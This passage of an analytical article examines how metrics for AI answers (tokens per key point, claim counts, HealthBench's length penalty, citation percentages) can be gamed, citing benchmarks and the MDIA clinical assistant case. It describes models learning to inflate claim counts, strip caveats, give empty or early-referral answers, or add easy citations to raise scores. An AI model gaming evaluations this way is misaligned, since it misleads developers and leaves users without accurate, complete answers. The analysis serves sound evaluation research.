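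Dividing the tokens by the key-point score gives about 5,350 before the change and 4,100 after it. Measured by this ratio, conciseness improved by 23%, although the reports lost almost two fifths of their key-point score. Another rule, which weighed relevance to the question against repetition, saved tokens with far less damage, using only 114,600 and keeping a key-point score of 63.5. The judge gave its reports 56.6, slightly less than the reports that had lost far more of the key points, so a developer could not have told from the judge's score which rule to avoid.

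### Raising the count without adding content

Splitting one fact into several counted points improves the ratio without removing anything, whereas leaving things out reduces the number of points as well as the number of tokens. A statement that 400 adults in a trial had 30% fewer migraines after 12 weeks can count as one finding, or as four: the trial had 400 participants, they were adults, it lasted 12 weeks, and migraines fell by 30%. If the 115-token answer about the medicines counts as six points instead of three, its score drops from 38.3 to 19.2 tokens per point with no change to the text. Adding a fact that takes 20 tokens and counts once would then make the score slightly worse.

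A language model usually splits the text into claims, and the result depends on the model and its instructions. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that some methods produce more subclaims than others from the same text, and that splitting can add claims the text never made or miss claims it did make. Splitting also affects the percentage of claims that are correct. A model trained against one claim counter could learn to write sentences that the counter splits into many claims. Lists of names, dates and figures split easily, but an argument in which each step depends on the last is harder to divide, so it may take 200 tokens and count as one claim.

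Measures that count claims without dividing by length have the same weakness. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, scores the amount of information by counting the claims that are supported or valid in themselves. It gives one point for every 15 such claims, up to a maximum of 10. A report with 60 such claims scores 4, but it would score 8 if its writer split each claim in two.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FinResearchBench*, use something that sounds more like a ratio. A language model turns a financial report into a tree whose nodes are either arguments or pieces of evidence. With $N$ nodes in total, of which $E$ are evidence, the score for information density is

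$$0.7 \times \min\bigl(100,\; 2(N-5)\bigr) \;+\; 0.3 \times 100\,\frac{E}{N}$$

for any report with at least five nodes. The fraction $E/N$ is the evidence density. Length appears nowhere in the formula, so padding costs nothing as long as it creates no new nodes. Splitting pays twice, because it raises both the number of nodes and the share that are evidence. A report with 10 arguments and 10 pieces of evidence scores 36. Splitting every piece of evidence in two raises the score to 55.

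Sun and colleagues also scored 20 reports written by human analysts alongside reports on the same topics from three AI systems. The analysts' reports had the highest overall score, 81.4, and the lowest information density, 46.2 compared with 46.7 to 49.8 for the AI systems. These differences are small and could be due to chance, but the reports that scored best on the rest of the benchmark clearly did not score best on density.

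The counting was also unreliable. Sun and colleagues tested it on 100 reports that they had generated from trees, so they knew each report's structure. The model found an average of 37 nodes in reports that had fewer than 25, and 48 in reports that had 50 or more. Its counts therefore barely differed between short reports and those of more than 30,000 words. Dividing length by this count would make short reports look much denser than they are, so a system could improve its ratio just by writing less.

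A model can also raise the count with trivial or repeated points. If duplicates are not removed, the same fact counts each time it appears in the introduction, the body and the summary. *DecMetrics* (2025) proposes checking that methods for splitting text into claims produce distinct claims, with no paraphrases or overlap. This would catch repetition but not irrelevant facts, which can still be distinct. *Super Research* (2026) addresses triviality with a coverage score that gives high-level conclusions more weight than intermediate insights, and intermediate insights more weight than individual facts.

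Weighting the points would change which ones survive in the example about the medicines. If the 200-token point about kidney function counts as ten ordinary points, the full answer improves to 33.0 tokens per unit of weight. The best score is now 23.6, for an answer with just that point and the 20-token one. This answer keeps the decisive information but still omits the other two points about the combination, which use too many tokens for their weight.

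More points are not always better for the reader either. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) compares AI agents that wrote investment memos from the same prompt, with a target of 900 to 1,200 words. Codex made 63.2 claims per memo on average, Qwen 53.3, Claude 49.8 and DeepSeek 48.4. The memos' actual lengths may have differed, but at 1,050 words each, Codex would have used 16.6 words per claim and DeepSeek 21.7, so a conciseness ratio would rank Codex first. Every extra claim improves the ratio, but an investor has to check that claim or rely on it unchecked.

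### Cutting tokens without cutting points

A writer can also shorten the text without changing the count, for example by cutting qualifications. "The drug reduced relapses" and "the drug reduced relapses in a small trial of adults with mild disease" may each count as one point, so the shorter version scores better even though it claims more than the trial showed. Setting the gain to zero points in the derivation shows that any text, however short, makes the ratio worse if it adds no counted point. This includes padding, but also definitions for beginners, explanations of how two findings fit together, and warnings about weak evidence.

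Terse notation has a similar effect. An answer can replace sentences with abbreviations, symbols and fragments that few readers other than specialists can decode. Readers then have to fill in what was left out. How much this improves the score depends on the unit of length, because an unusual abbreviation has few characters but may take several tokens. Different models also divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, so characters are the safer unit for comparing models.

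A model can also move text to where the measure does not count it. If only the main text counts towards length, explanations can go into footnotes, an appendix or an attached file. Hidden reasoning, which many models produce before they answer, is a larger version of this problem. A length measure that includes it reflects the computation used to produce the answer, while one that excludes it reflects the effort of reading the answer. Both are reasonable to measure, but a model that generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning for a 200-token answer does very badly on the first and very well on the second.

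### Averages that change the winner

A benchmark can calculate a system's overall ratio by dividing its total tokens by its total evidence points, or by averaging the ratios for each answer. The two methods can rank systems differently, as in this example with two answers per system.

| | First answer | Second answer | Total tokens / total points | Mean of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 100 tokens, 10 points | 300 tokens, 3 points | 30.8 | 55 |
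| System Y | 200 tokens, 10 points | 210 tokens, 3 points | 31.5 | 45 |

X is better on totals, but Y is better on the mean of the ratios because it does better on three-point answers. In that mean, a token saved on a three-point answer counts more than three times as much as one saved on a ten-point answer, whereas totals count every saved token equally.

If the ratio is inverted to points per 100 tokens, X scores 10 and 1, averaging 5.5, while Y scores 5 and 1.4, averaging 3.2, so X now wins on the mean of the ratios too. The largest values dominate a mean, and these come from the wordiest answers in tokens per point but the densest in points per token. The totals give the same ranking either way. A developer who can choose between these methods after seeing the data can often choose the winner. A system tuned for mean points per token can also gain a lot from a few extremely short answers,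 even if the rest stay wordy.

This matters for a measure in actual use. *DR. BENCH* (2025) tests AI systems on 214 tasks that call for a long report. Its overall score combines rubric results with measures of topical focus and trustworthy sources, and can reach 120. It also reports an efficiency measure called Contribution/Token:

$$\text{Contribution/Token} = \frac{\text{overall score}}{\text{total tokens} - \text{input tokens}}$$

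The benchmark calculates this ratio for each report and averages the results. For most systems the average is close to the mean score divided by the mean length, but for Qwen's research agent the published figure is 0.0100, while its mean score of 34.6 and mean length of 9,258 tokens give 0.0037. A few very short reports could explain the gap. If one report in ten had used 500 tokens and the others about 10,230, all with the same score, the average ratio would be 0.0100. Missing or incorrect token counts could have the same effect. Perplexity's Sonar agent has a published figure of 0.0043 and a ratio of means of 0.0041, so Qwen is more than twice as efficient as Sonar by the published figures but slightly less efficient by the ratio of means.

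### A score with a ceiling

Contribution/Token is most useful for comparing systems with similar overall scores. Kimi-K2 scored 32.1 using 2,079 tokens per report, and OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 32.9 using 25,038, which gives them efficiencies of 0.0164 and 0.0014. A buyer can see that Kimi-K2 gets nearly the same score with a twelfth of the tokens. The count includes reasoning, so o3-deep-research's reports were not necessarily twelve times as long.

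When systems differ in quality, the measure favours those that write shorter reports. GPT-4o with web search ranked first on efficiency, at 0.0247, with 1,005 tokens per report. Its overall score of 22.6 ranked ninth of 13. Kimi-K2 scored 9.5 points higher with 1,074 more tokens per report, a gain of about 0.009 points per extra token. The marginal rule applies here with score in place of evidence points: the gain per extra token is well below GPT-4o's average, so Kimi-K2 has a worse ratio despite its better reports.

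The number of facts in a report can keep growing with its length, but its overall score has a maximum, so its efficiency must eventually fall, however dense it is with information. *DR. BENCH* defends the measure by arguing that long reports can still be efficient if they stay dense, and that only redundant or off-topic text lowers their efficiency. But a perfect report, with a score of 120, would have an efficiency of just 0.0048 at 25,038 tokens, a fifth of what GPT-4o got for reports with a score of 22.6. It would have to use fewer than about 4,900 tokens to match GPT-4o.

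### Comparing an answer with a shorter one

Two other measures avoid counting points by asking how much shorter the answer could have been. Ghafari, Kol and colleagues (2025), in *ConCISE*, have a language model write three shortened versions of an answer: a paraphrased summary, a selection of its most relevant sentences, and a copy without the non-essential words. If $A$ is the length of the answer in words, and $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ are the lengths of the shortened versions, the score is

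$$\text{ConCISE} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{S_1}{A}+\frac{S_2}{A}+\frac{S_3}{A}\right)$$

An answer that cannot be shortened scores 1. (The paper defines its symbols inconsistently, and this is the reading that fits its results.) A second prompt checks whether the shortened versions keep the meaning and all the names and dates, but the formula does not use the result.

Ghafari and colleagues tested ConCISE on answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages and on padded versions of the same answers. GPT-4o wrote the padded versions, with instructions to add filler and repetition but no new facts. The rank correlation between ConCISE and human ratings of conciseness was between 0.47 and 0.63, depending on which model did the shortening. When a model was asked directly for a conciseness score, the correlation was −0.11. When people judged which of two answers was more concise, ConCISE matched their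 choice at least 90% of the time.

These are good results for detecting padding, but they show little about answers that leave things out, because both versions of each answer contained the same facts. ConCISE compares an answer only with shortened versions of itself, so an answer that omits everything important can get a perfect score if it is too brief to shorten, such as "Yes". Ghafari and colleagues, who work at an Australian bank, also warn that the measure may count necessary text as redundant, such as the disclosures that financial regulations require.

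Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, criticise ConCISE for using the answer as its own reference. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, and people wrote that answer in advance. The prompts are simple factual questions, requests for a single line of code, and messages too vague to answer, for which the right reply is a short request for clarification. The score for a reply of $L$ characters to a prompt whose minimal answer has $B$ characters is

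$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

A lower score is better. The benchmark takes the median score in each of the three categories and averages the medians. Because the score is a difference and not a ratio, a model cannot improve it by adding points to its answer. A model also gains nothing from an answer shorter than the minimal one.

The benchmark does not penalise replies for being too short or check whether they are correct. For the question about the largest planet, "Jupiter", "Mars" and an empty reply all score zero, the best possible score. Borisov and colleagues left out a correctness check because almost any current model can answer these prompts, which is reasonable for a survey of models not trained on the score. Using the same formula as a training reward would teach a model to write nothing. Because each category's result is a median, a model could also write an essay in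 reply to almost half the prompts in a category without affecting its result. The score does not count formatting characters or hidden reasoning.

Of the 76 models in the comparison, the most concise was GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, with an average of 22.7 excess characters. Borisov and colleagues take this as evidence that wordiness comes from how developers train assistants and is not a necessary result of greater ability. GPT-5's result partly supports this, since it had the lowest excess on factual questions, at 8.5 characters. But the ranking is not a reason to choose GPT-3.5 Turbo for a hard question. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail helps, so that the benchmark does not reward excessive brevity.

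### The brevity penalty and other repairs

Researchers in machine translation faced the same problem more than twenty years ago. BLEU, which a group at IBM introduced in 2002, compares a machine's translation with translations by people. Its main component is precision, the share of the machine's words and short phrases that also appear in a human version. A system could get very high precision by translating only the few words it was sure of. BLEU therefore multiplies precision by a brevity penalty,

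$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the length of the machine's output and $r$ that of the human translation. An output of 18 words where the human used 20 keeps 89% of its score. An output of 5 words keeps 5%, even if every word is right. BLEU adds up the lengths over the whole test set before applying the penalty, because a sentence-by-sentence penalty would be too harsh on small differences in short sentences.

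The repair works because padding lowers precision and cutting triggers the penalty. It also depends on a human translation to indicate roughly how long the output should be. An open-ended question has no such reference length, so an equivalent penalty would have to use a list of the points a sufficient answer needs.

The TREC evaluations of question answering took this approach in 2003. Assessors listed the essential points for each question and checked how many of them an answer included. They could not measure precision properly, because nobody could agree on how to count everything else in the answer. They used length instead, which Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, called "a crude approximation to concept precision" that was still good enough to correlate with people's judgments. Each relevant point earned an allowance of 100 characters. An answer within its total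 allowance had a precision of 1, and a longer one had a precision equal to the allowance divided by the length. The final score combined this with recall, the share of essential points covered, and gave recall much more weight:

$$F = \frac{26\,P R}{25\,P + R}$$

Here $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. This score reverses the ranking in the medicines example. Suppose all six points are essential and a token has four characters, so the allowance is 25 tokens per point. The full answer has a precision of 0.30, a recall of 1 and a final score of 0.92. The three-point answer has a higher precision of 0.65, but it covers only half the points and scores 0.50. The length measure is still a capped ratio of characters to points, but it does less harm here because omitting a point lowers the score more than the shorter text raises it.

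Researchers can also keep a conciseness measure separate from the main score. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) had models restore scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and explain what they mean. One of their six measures is information density, which is higher when an explanation conveys more per token. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote out its reasoning first, it restored 42% of the expressions instead of 30%, but its information density fell from 0.54 to 0.25. A developer who looked only at density would have chosen the setting that did worse on restoration, the main task.

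### When the ratio is informative

If two answers cover the same points, the one with fewer tokens per point has less padding. For example, a 360-token version of the six-point answer uses 60 tokens per point instead of 82.5. But when coverage is equal, the ratio ranks answers exactly as their lengths do. A developer who reports coverage and length separately therefore loses no information, and can also see when answers get shorter but cover fewer points.

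Even when coverage is unequal, the ratio may describe systems reasonably well if nobody has optimised for it. For *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 reports from each of four commercial research systems. They counted each pairing of a claim with a source cited for it, and had a language model rate the reports from 0 to 4. Dividing the average report length by the average number of pairs gives the following ratios.

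| System | Tokens per report | Claim–source pairs | Tokens per pair | Comprehensiveness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5,467 | 116.5 | 46.9 | 3.80 | 3.54 |
| Perplexity | 1,245 | 24.7 | 50.4 | 3.16 | 3.07 |
| OpenAI | 6,918 | 109.3 | 63.3 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Gemini | 9,235 | 78.3 | 117.9 | 3.65 | 2.93 |

The ratio ranks the four systems in the same order as overall quality, except that the middle two are swapped. It is a poor guide to comprehensiveness, since Perplexity ranks second on the ratio but last on comprehensiveness, and Gemini ranks last on the ratio but second on comprehensiveness. Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern for either overall quality or comprehensiveness.

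A system could also improve its ratio by attaching a second link to every claim, because a claim with two sources counts as two pairs. Fan and colleagues found that sources fully supported 71% of OpenAI's pairs but only 56% of Perplexity's. Counting only fully supported pairs would eliminate Perplexity's advantage, putting both systems at about 90 tokens per pair.

A ratio can remain useful even when models are trained directly on it, if its numerator is hard to inflate. *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) describes training models to solve mathematics and science problems with less reasoning. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and training uses only those with the most reward per token. This removed 71% to 85% of the extra length that ordinary GRPO training had added, with small losses of accuracy that were not statistically significant. The reward depends on a final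 answer that a program can check, and the model cannot split one correct answer into several or swap it for an easier one. Users also lose little when the reasoning is shorter, because it is only a means to that answer, whereas in an open-ended answer the explanation is often what the user asked for.

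## Rubric scores with a price on length

Long answers tend to score higher on rubrics because every extra sentence is another chance to meet a criterion, and the usual formula doesn't account for length. An answer that lists eight possible causes of a headache will probably match more of a physician's criteria than one that names the three most likely. More text also helps to avoid deductions for omissions, and it lowers the score only if it contains a listed fault, such as a wrong dose. A model without access to the rubric therefore scores best by including anything that might be on it.

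A benchmark can subtract a fixed penalty for every extra character, instead of dividing by length as conciseness ratios do. OpenAI began reporting its HealthBench scores this way in April 2026, in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). A system card is the document that a developer publishes about the testing of a new model. OpenAI made the change because unnecessarily long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians, and because length can raise scores without making the answers safer or more usable.

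### The formula and the prices

The adjusted score is

$$S_{\text{adj}} = S - p\cdot\frac{L-2000}{500}$$

where $S$ is the rubric score on a scale from 0 to 100, $L$ is the length of the final answer in characters, and $p$ is the price of 500 characters. An answer of 2,000 characters, or roughly 330 words, keeps its score. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them at the same rate. The price is 2.99 points on HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard and 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which uses only the consensus criteria. It is 1.47 on HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 conversations in which clinicians ask for help with their work.

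OpenAI estimated the length penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how the score changed with length. Each penalty is therefore roughly the number of points a model gains by writing 500 more characters in answer to the same questions. A developer who only turns up the verbosity gains that many points and loses them in the adjustment. This is a sensible way to remove the advantage of wordiness, but it doesn't measure how much 500 extra characters burden a reader. The longer answers contain useful information as well as padding, and the adjustment penalises both equally.

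The length penalties probably differ because the benchmarks leave different amounts of room for improvement. OpenAI's models already score about 95 on Consensus, so extra text can add almost nothing, whereas on Hard their raw scores are below 42 and many criteria remain unmet. The linear penalty is also a simplification. If the first few hundred characters of an answer earn more than the last few hundred, as seems likely, then adding text still raises the adjusted score when an answer is very short but not when it is very long.

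### How the price reorders models

The table shows the HealthBench results in the GPT-5.5 card, sorted by raw score.

| Model | Raw score | Mean length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 |

With the length penalty, GPT-5.1 drops from first place to last, while the other four keep their order. Its answers were 1,318 characters longer than GPT-5's and earned only 1.1 more points, so any penalty above about 0.4 points per 500 characters would have put GPT-5 ahead. GPT-5.1's fall to last place depends more on the exact penalty. At half the penalty, it would have been about level with GPT-5.5 in third place.

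Length does not guarantee a high raw score. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.1 again wrote the longest answers, at 4,863 characters, but had the lowest raw score of the five models, 48.0. The length adjustment lowered its score to 39.6.

### Newer system cards

The length penalties had not changed by September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both give the adjusted score first, then the raw score and mean length in brackets. Each cell in the next table puts the raw score first, then the adjusted score and the mean length in characters.

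| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 → 56.5 (2,313) | 33.8 → 31.5 (2,289) | 57.2 → 51.8 (3,818) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 → 57.0 (1,764) | 31.1 → 33.1 (1,751) | 64.1 → 60.5 (3,228) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 → 58.3 (1,760) | 34.2 → 36.6 (1,697) | 68.2 → 64.7 (3,185) |

GPT-5.6 Sol earned fewer rubric points than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard, but its adjusted scores are higher because its answers are shorter. OpenAI describes its performance as flat on HealthBench and improved on Hard. With a length penalty below about 2.5 points per 500 characters, GPT-5.6 Sol would score lower than GPT-5.5 on Hard. The improvement on HealthBench Professional is much more convincing, because the answers there became shorter and still earned 6.9 more raw points. OpenAI recommends that benchmark for measuring further progress and says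 that gains on it have predicted gains on its other held-out tests much better.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, applies OpenAI's method and reports both raw and adjusted scores. The adjustment lowers Fable 5.1's score from 66.7 to 60 on HealthBench and from 74.2 to 62.1 on HealthBench Professional. These reductions imply that its answers averaged about 3,100 characters on HealthBench and 6,100 on HealthBench Professional. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters on the latter.

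On the Professional benchmark, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.0 points on raw scores but trails by 2.6 on length-adjusted scores. The two companies' scores are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic used its own Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Even with a common judge, the order of two models this close in score and this far apart in length would depend on the size of the length penalty. These two would tie if the penalty were about 1.0 point per 500 characters instead of 1.47. OpenAI also estimated the penalty from its own models, and extra length may add more or fewer points to Claude models' scores.

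Independent evaluators have started to use the adjusted score too. *InclusionMed* (2026) ranks 22 models by their average on five medical benchmarks, one of which is HealthBench Professional with the length adjustment. Gemini 4 Argon leads with 49.1, followed by two Claude models with 48.9. That 0.2-point lead in the average corresponds to 1 point on HealthBench Professional, which is the length penalty for 340 characters.

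### What is worth writing under a price

Suppose a piece of text takes $c$ characters and might meet a criterion worth $v$ points on the 100-point scale, and the judge gives credit with probability $q$. Including it raises the expected score if

$$q\,v > p\cdot\frac{c}{500}$$

The table applies this to a criterion worth 2% of a rubric's positive points, assuming the judge is certain to give credit. It also shows how much the adjustment adds to the score of an empty answer.

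| Benchmark | Price of 500 characters | Longest text worth writing for 2 points | Bonus at zero length |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 680 characters | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 334 characters | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 255 characters | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 5,000 characters | 0.8 |

Unlike the limit under a conciseness ratio, this limit rises with the value of the criterion and does not tighten as the rest of the answer gets shorter. In the example of the two medicines, the 200-token passage about kidney function, or about 800 characters, would lower the score by 4.8 points under HealthBench's length penalty. It would stay in the answer if the rubric gave it at least 5% of the positive points, as it should, since this fact decides the question.

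Without a length penalty, a model can add a warning or an explanation for beginners that the rubric doesn't list without lowering its score. With the penalty, 300 characters of such text lower the score by 1.8 points on HealthBench and 2.4 on HealthBench Hard. Optimising for the adjusted score therefore favours removing whatever the physicians forgot to list, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result would predict.

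The length penalty deters guessing only when the guess is unlikely to match a rubric criterion. On HealthBench, adding a lifestyle tip of 100 characters lowers the score by 0.6 points. If the matching criterion would be worth 10 points, the tip raises the expected score whenever the rubric has more than a 6% chance of containing that criterion. On HealthBench Professional, a 3% chance is enough. A developer who adds three well-chosen tips to every answer may therefore still gain points.

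The length penalty also doesn't correct a rubric with the wrong priorities. In the sore-neck example, the texting tip would still outweigh the advice on when to see a doctor, because both are so short that the penalty hardly affects either. The penalty can make matters worse when the judge gives credit for an empty claim. At HealthBench's rate, a 3,000-character derivation would lose 17.9 points, while a sentence saying that the answer contains a derivation would lose less than one, so if the judge accepts both, the sentence scores higher.

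### The bonus for short answers

Answers below 2,000 characters gain points, so an empty answer starts with 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard before the judge considers any criteria. The 15.7 points are more than half of GPT-5.1's adjusted score of 25.4 on Hard. Both starting scores are calculated from the published length adjustments, not measured in a test.

Deductions for omissions may cancel the bonus. Suppose a rubric on HealthBench Hard has 50 positive points and deducts 8 if an answer fails to recommend emergency care. An empty answer then loses 16 percentage points, slightly more than it gained from the bonus. Whether an empty answer keeps any bonus on average depends on how many conversations have such criteria and on the order of the calculation. *InclusionMed* explains that HealthBench Professional adjusts each answer's score before averaging and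 applies a floor and a ceiling only to the final mean. An answer's omission penalties and bonus therefore both count in full. If the benchmark instead raised negative rubric scores to zero before adding the bonus, an empty answer would always keep all of it.

A model that gives up early on difficult questions is a more plausible risk than one that says nothing, which no developer is likely to release. On HealthBench Hard, a 200-character reply that tells the user to ask a doctor gets a bonus of 14.1 points. A full answer of 2,000 characters gets no bonus, so it must earn more than 14.1 additional rubric points to score higher. GPT-5.5 averages 33.8 raw points on this benchmark and would usually manage this. But in conversations where a model is likely to earn few rubric points, training on the adjusted score would favour the short reply. Sometimes that would be an improvement, because a brief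 referral is better than a long, mistaken answer. In other cases the user would lose an incomplete but useful answer.

Since July 2026, OpenAI's cards have stated that prompts do not include details of the length penalty. A model therefore can't read the formula during the test and adapt its answers to it, but a developer can still train a model on the adjusted score or set a target length with the formula in mind.

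### The MDIA case

Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe a developer doing the latter. MDIA is a clinical assistant that TietAI built on Google's Gemini models. It passes a question through a chain of steps that search medical sources, choose a specialist prompt, write the answer and check it. The team tested successive versions on all 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.

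Because the benchmark penalises length, MDIA's developers added instructions to its last two steps to keep the body of an answer within 3,000 characters. These steps were to cut filler, preambles and needless headings, but never drug doses, thresholds, time limits, warning signs or possible diagnoses. The mean length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 0.6166 to 0.6272. This increased MDIA's lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, from 2.7 to 3.7 points.

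Undoing the adjustment gives a different picture. On the 0–1 scale, the price is 0.0000294 per character, so the raw scores are

$$0.6166 + 0.0000294 \times 2383 \approx 0.687 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6272 + 0.0000294 \times 789 \approx 0.650$$

The shorter answers earned 3.6 fewer rubric points out of 100 but gained 4.7 from the length adjustment. This calculation assumes that the published scores include the adjustment. They almost certainly do, because Cruz and Rey-Blanco attribute the rise to a "reduced length penalty", although they give the scoring formula once without it. Despite the instruction never to cut content, the shorter answers left out some material that had been meeting rubric criteria. The net gain of 1.1 points is small compared with the standard error of about 2.3 points that they report for a single score, although testing both versions on the same conversations makes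 the comparison somewhat more precise.

The paper gives contradictory results for a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its table of versions, the Gemini score fell from 0.6771 to 0.6585 when the answers got shorter, but a footnote says it rose from 0.6585 to 0.6771. The table is more likely to be right, because the abstract gives 0.6585 for MDIA, the introduction gives 0.6771 for the older version, and the sentence after the footnote refers to a "split result". If the table is right, the two judges disagree about whether the change was an improvement. It is unclear whether the Gemini scores include the length adjustment. If they do, the raw score under Gemini fell by about 6.5 points, nearly twice as much as under GPT-5.4.

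Whether this counts as gaming depends on whether doctors are better off with the shorter answers, and there is a good case that they are. The answers became 36% shorter and lost only about 5% of their rubric points, a trade-off that a busy clinician might well accept. OpenAI's formula also encourages this trade-off. An OpenAI model would typically lose 4.7 raw points if its verbosity were turned down by the same number of characters. MDIA lost 3.6, so its instructions were a better way to shorten the answers than a plain verbosity setting would have been.

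But the higher score is weak evidence that the answers improved. The length penalty is based on what extra text earns on the rubric, not on what clinicians would give up for a shorter answer. The average also doesn't show which criteria the answers stopped meeting. Losing a few optional details would be harmless, but losing one contraindication could outweigh all the time saved. A list of the lost criteria would help settle whether the answers improved, as would a blind comparison in which clinicians choose between the two versions. On the present evidence, the change looks more like an intended trade-off than deliberate gaming, but it would still be gaming if the answers got worse.

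The team's choice of target also shows that ordinary score data reveal little about the effect of deliberately shortening answers. In its results, answers below 2,000 characters had a mean score of 0.47, those of 2,000 to 3,000 characters had 0.68, and those of 4,000 to 5,000 had 0.71. But these groups contain answers to different questions, some of which need more text than others, so the scores don't show what would happen to a 4,500-character answer if it had to fit into 3,000.

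### Other ways to control for length

Evaluators faced the same problem earlier with judges that compare whole answers. AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions, has a language model choose between a system's answer and one from a baseline model, and reports how often the system wins. The judge tended to prefer longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues corrected for this with a regression. In simplified form, it predicts the judge's choice for instruction $x$ as

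$$P(\text{system wins}) = \sigma\!\left(a + b\,\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + c_x\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term $a$ stands for the system's general quality relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ for the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ for the typical size of such differences, and $c_x$ for the effect of the instruction. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length matter little more than large ones. After fitting the regression, they set $\Delta$ to zero and calculated how often the system would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

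The correction worked well. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or verbose, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With length control, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

OpenAI derived its adjustment from a similar measurement, but measured only once and then fixed the result. A fixed length penalty is easy to understand, and anyone can apply it to a single answer. Developers can also tune for it, since they know exactly how much each cut will raise the score. The regression estimates the effect of length anew for each system, so there is no published penalty to tune for, but it is harder to check and can be gamed in a different way. A system could answer well where it can and write only a few characters elsewhere. The regression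 might then attribute the losses to shortness and predict that the system would win far more often at equal length. Dubois and colleagues limited the size of the length effect to make this trick less effective.

A hard cap on length is simpler than a length penalty. If a benchmark ignores everything after 3,000 characters, nobody has to estimate how large the penalty should be, and an empty answer earns no bonus. But extra text below the cap carries no penalty, so there is still an incentive to fill the space. Once an answer reaches the cap, content the rubric omits is the first to be cut. A single cap also suits few benchmarks, because a question about a dose may need one sentence and a discharge summary several paragraphs.

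Length-matched comparison needs no length penalty because it compares only answers of similar length. An evaluator can ask all systems to write to the same length or select pairs of answers whose lengths already match. The first approach may force a system to write at a length it would never produce on its own, and the second discards data. Neither can show which length would serve readers best. Gamed answers can also have faults unrelated to length, and in at least one experiment shortening them did not restore their quality.

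Still, some results are much easier to interpret because the models' answers have similar average lengths. On HealthBench, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differ by only 38 characters on average, and GPT-5.5 scores 2.7 raw points higher. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 4 characters, and GPT-6 Astra scores 1.3 points higher. Any reasonable length penalty would hardly change these gaps, although answers to individual questions may still differ in length. A fair comparison of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional would need both answers of similar length and a common judge.

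## Percentages of claims that are cited or correct

A developer can raise the percentage of cited claims in a report without finding any new evidence, by removing claims that have no source or adding claims that are easy to source. The term "citation percentage" covers several measures, and an answer can do well on one and badly on another.

The simplest citation measure is the share of sentences that carry a citation. A program can calculate it without opening the sources, so a link to an unrelated page counts as much as a link to the right one. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) introduced ALCE, a benchmark that uses two stricter measures. Citation recall is the share of sentences supported by their cited passages, and citation precision is the share of citations that help to support their sentence. Some benchmarks also count an answer's citations or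 the different sources it cites.

Citation recall divides by the number of sentences in the answer, so it leaves out anything the answer should have said but didn't, and a trivial sentence has the same weight as the main conclusion. Citation precision divides by the number of citations, so sentences without a citation don't affect it. A count of supported claims has no denominator, so unsupported claims don't lower it.

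Researchers don't use the term "citation recall" consistently. Kolukuluru and colleagues use it for the fraction of claims linked to a retrievable source, which is closer to the simple share of cited sentences. They note that this measure does not by itself establish factual correctness. It also doesn't show that a report is complete. Under one of their rules for discarding retrieved material, citation recall stayed at about 96% while the key-point score fell from 70.2 to 43.3.

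### The same evidence at 60%, 80% and 100%

Suppose a report makes 40 claims. Thirty have one citation each, and 24 of these citations support their claim. The other ten are caveats and the writer's own inferences, and have no citation. The table shows how each measure changes when the writer edits the report.

| Change to the report | Claims with a citation | Citation recall | Citation precision | Supporting citations |
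|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 60% | 80% | 24 |
| Remove the six bad citations but keep the claims | 60% | 60% | 100% | 24 |
| Add unrelated links to the ten uncited claims | 100% | 60% | 60% | 24 |
| Delete all 16 unsupported claims | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24 |
| Add 40 easy claims with good citations | 88% | 80% | 91% | 64 |

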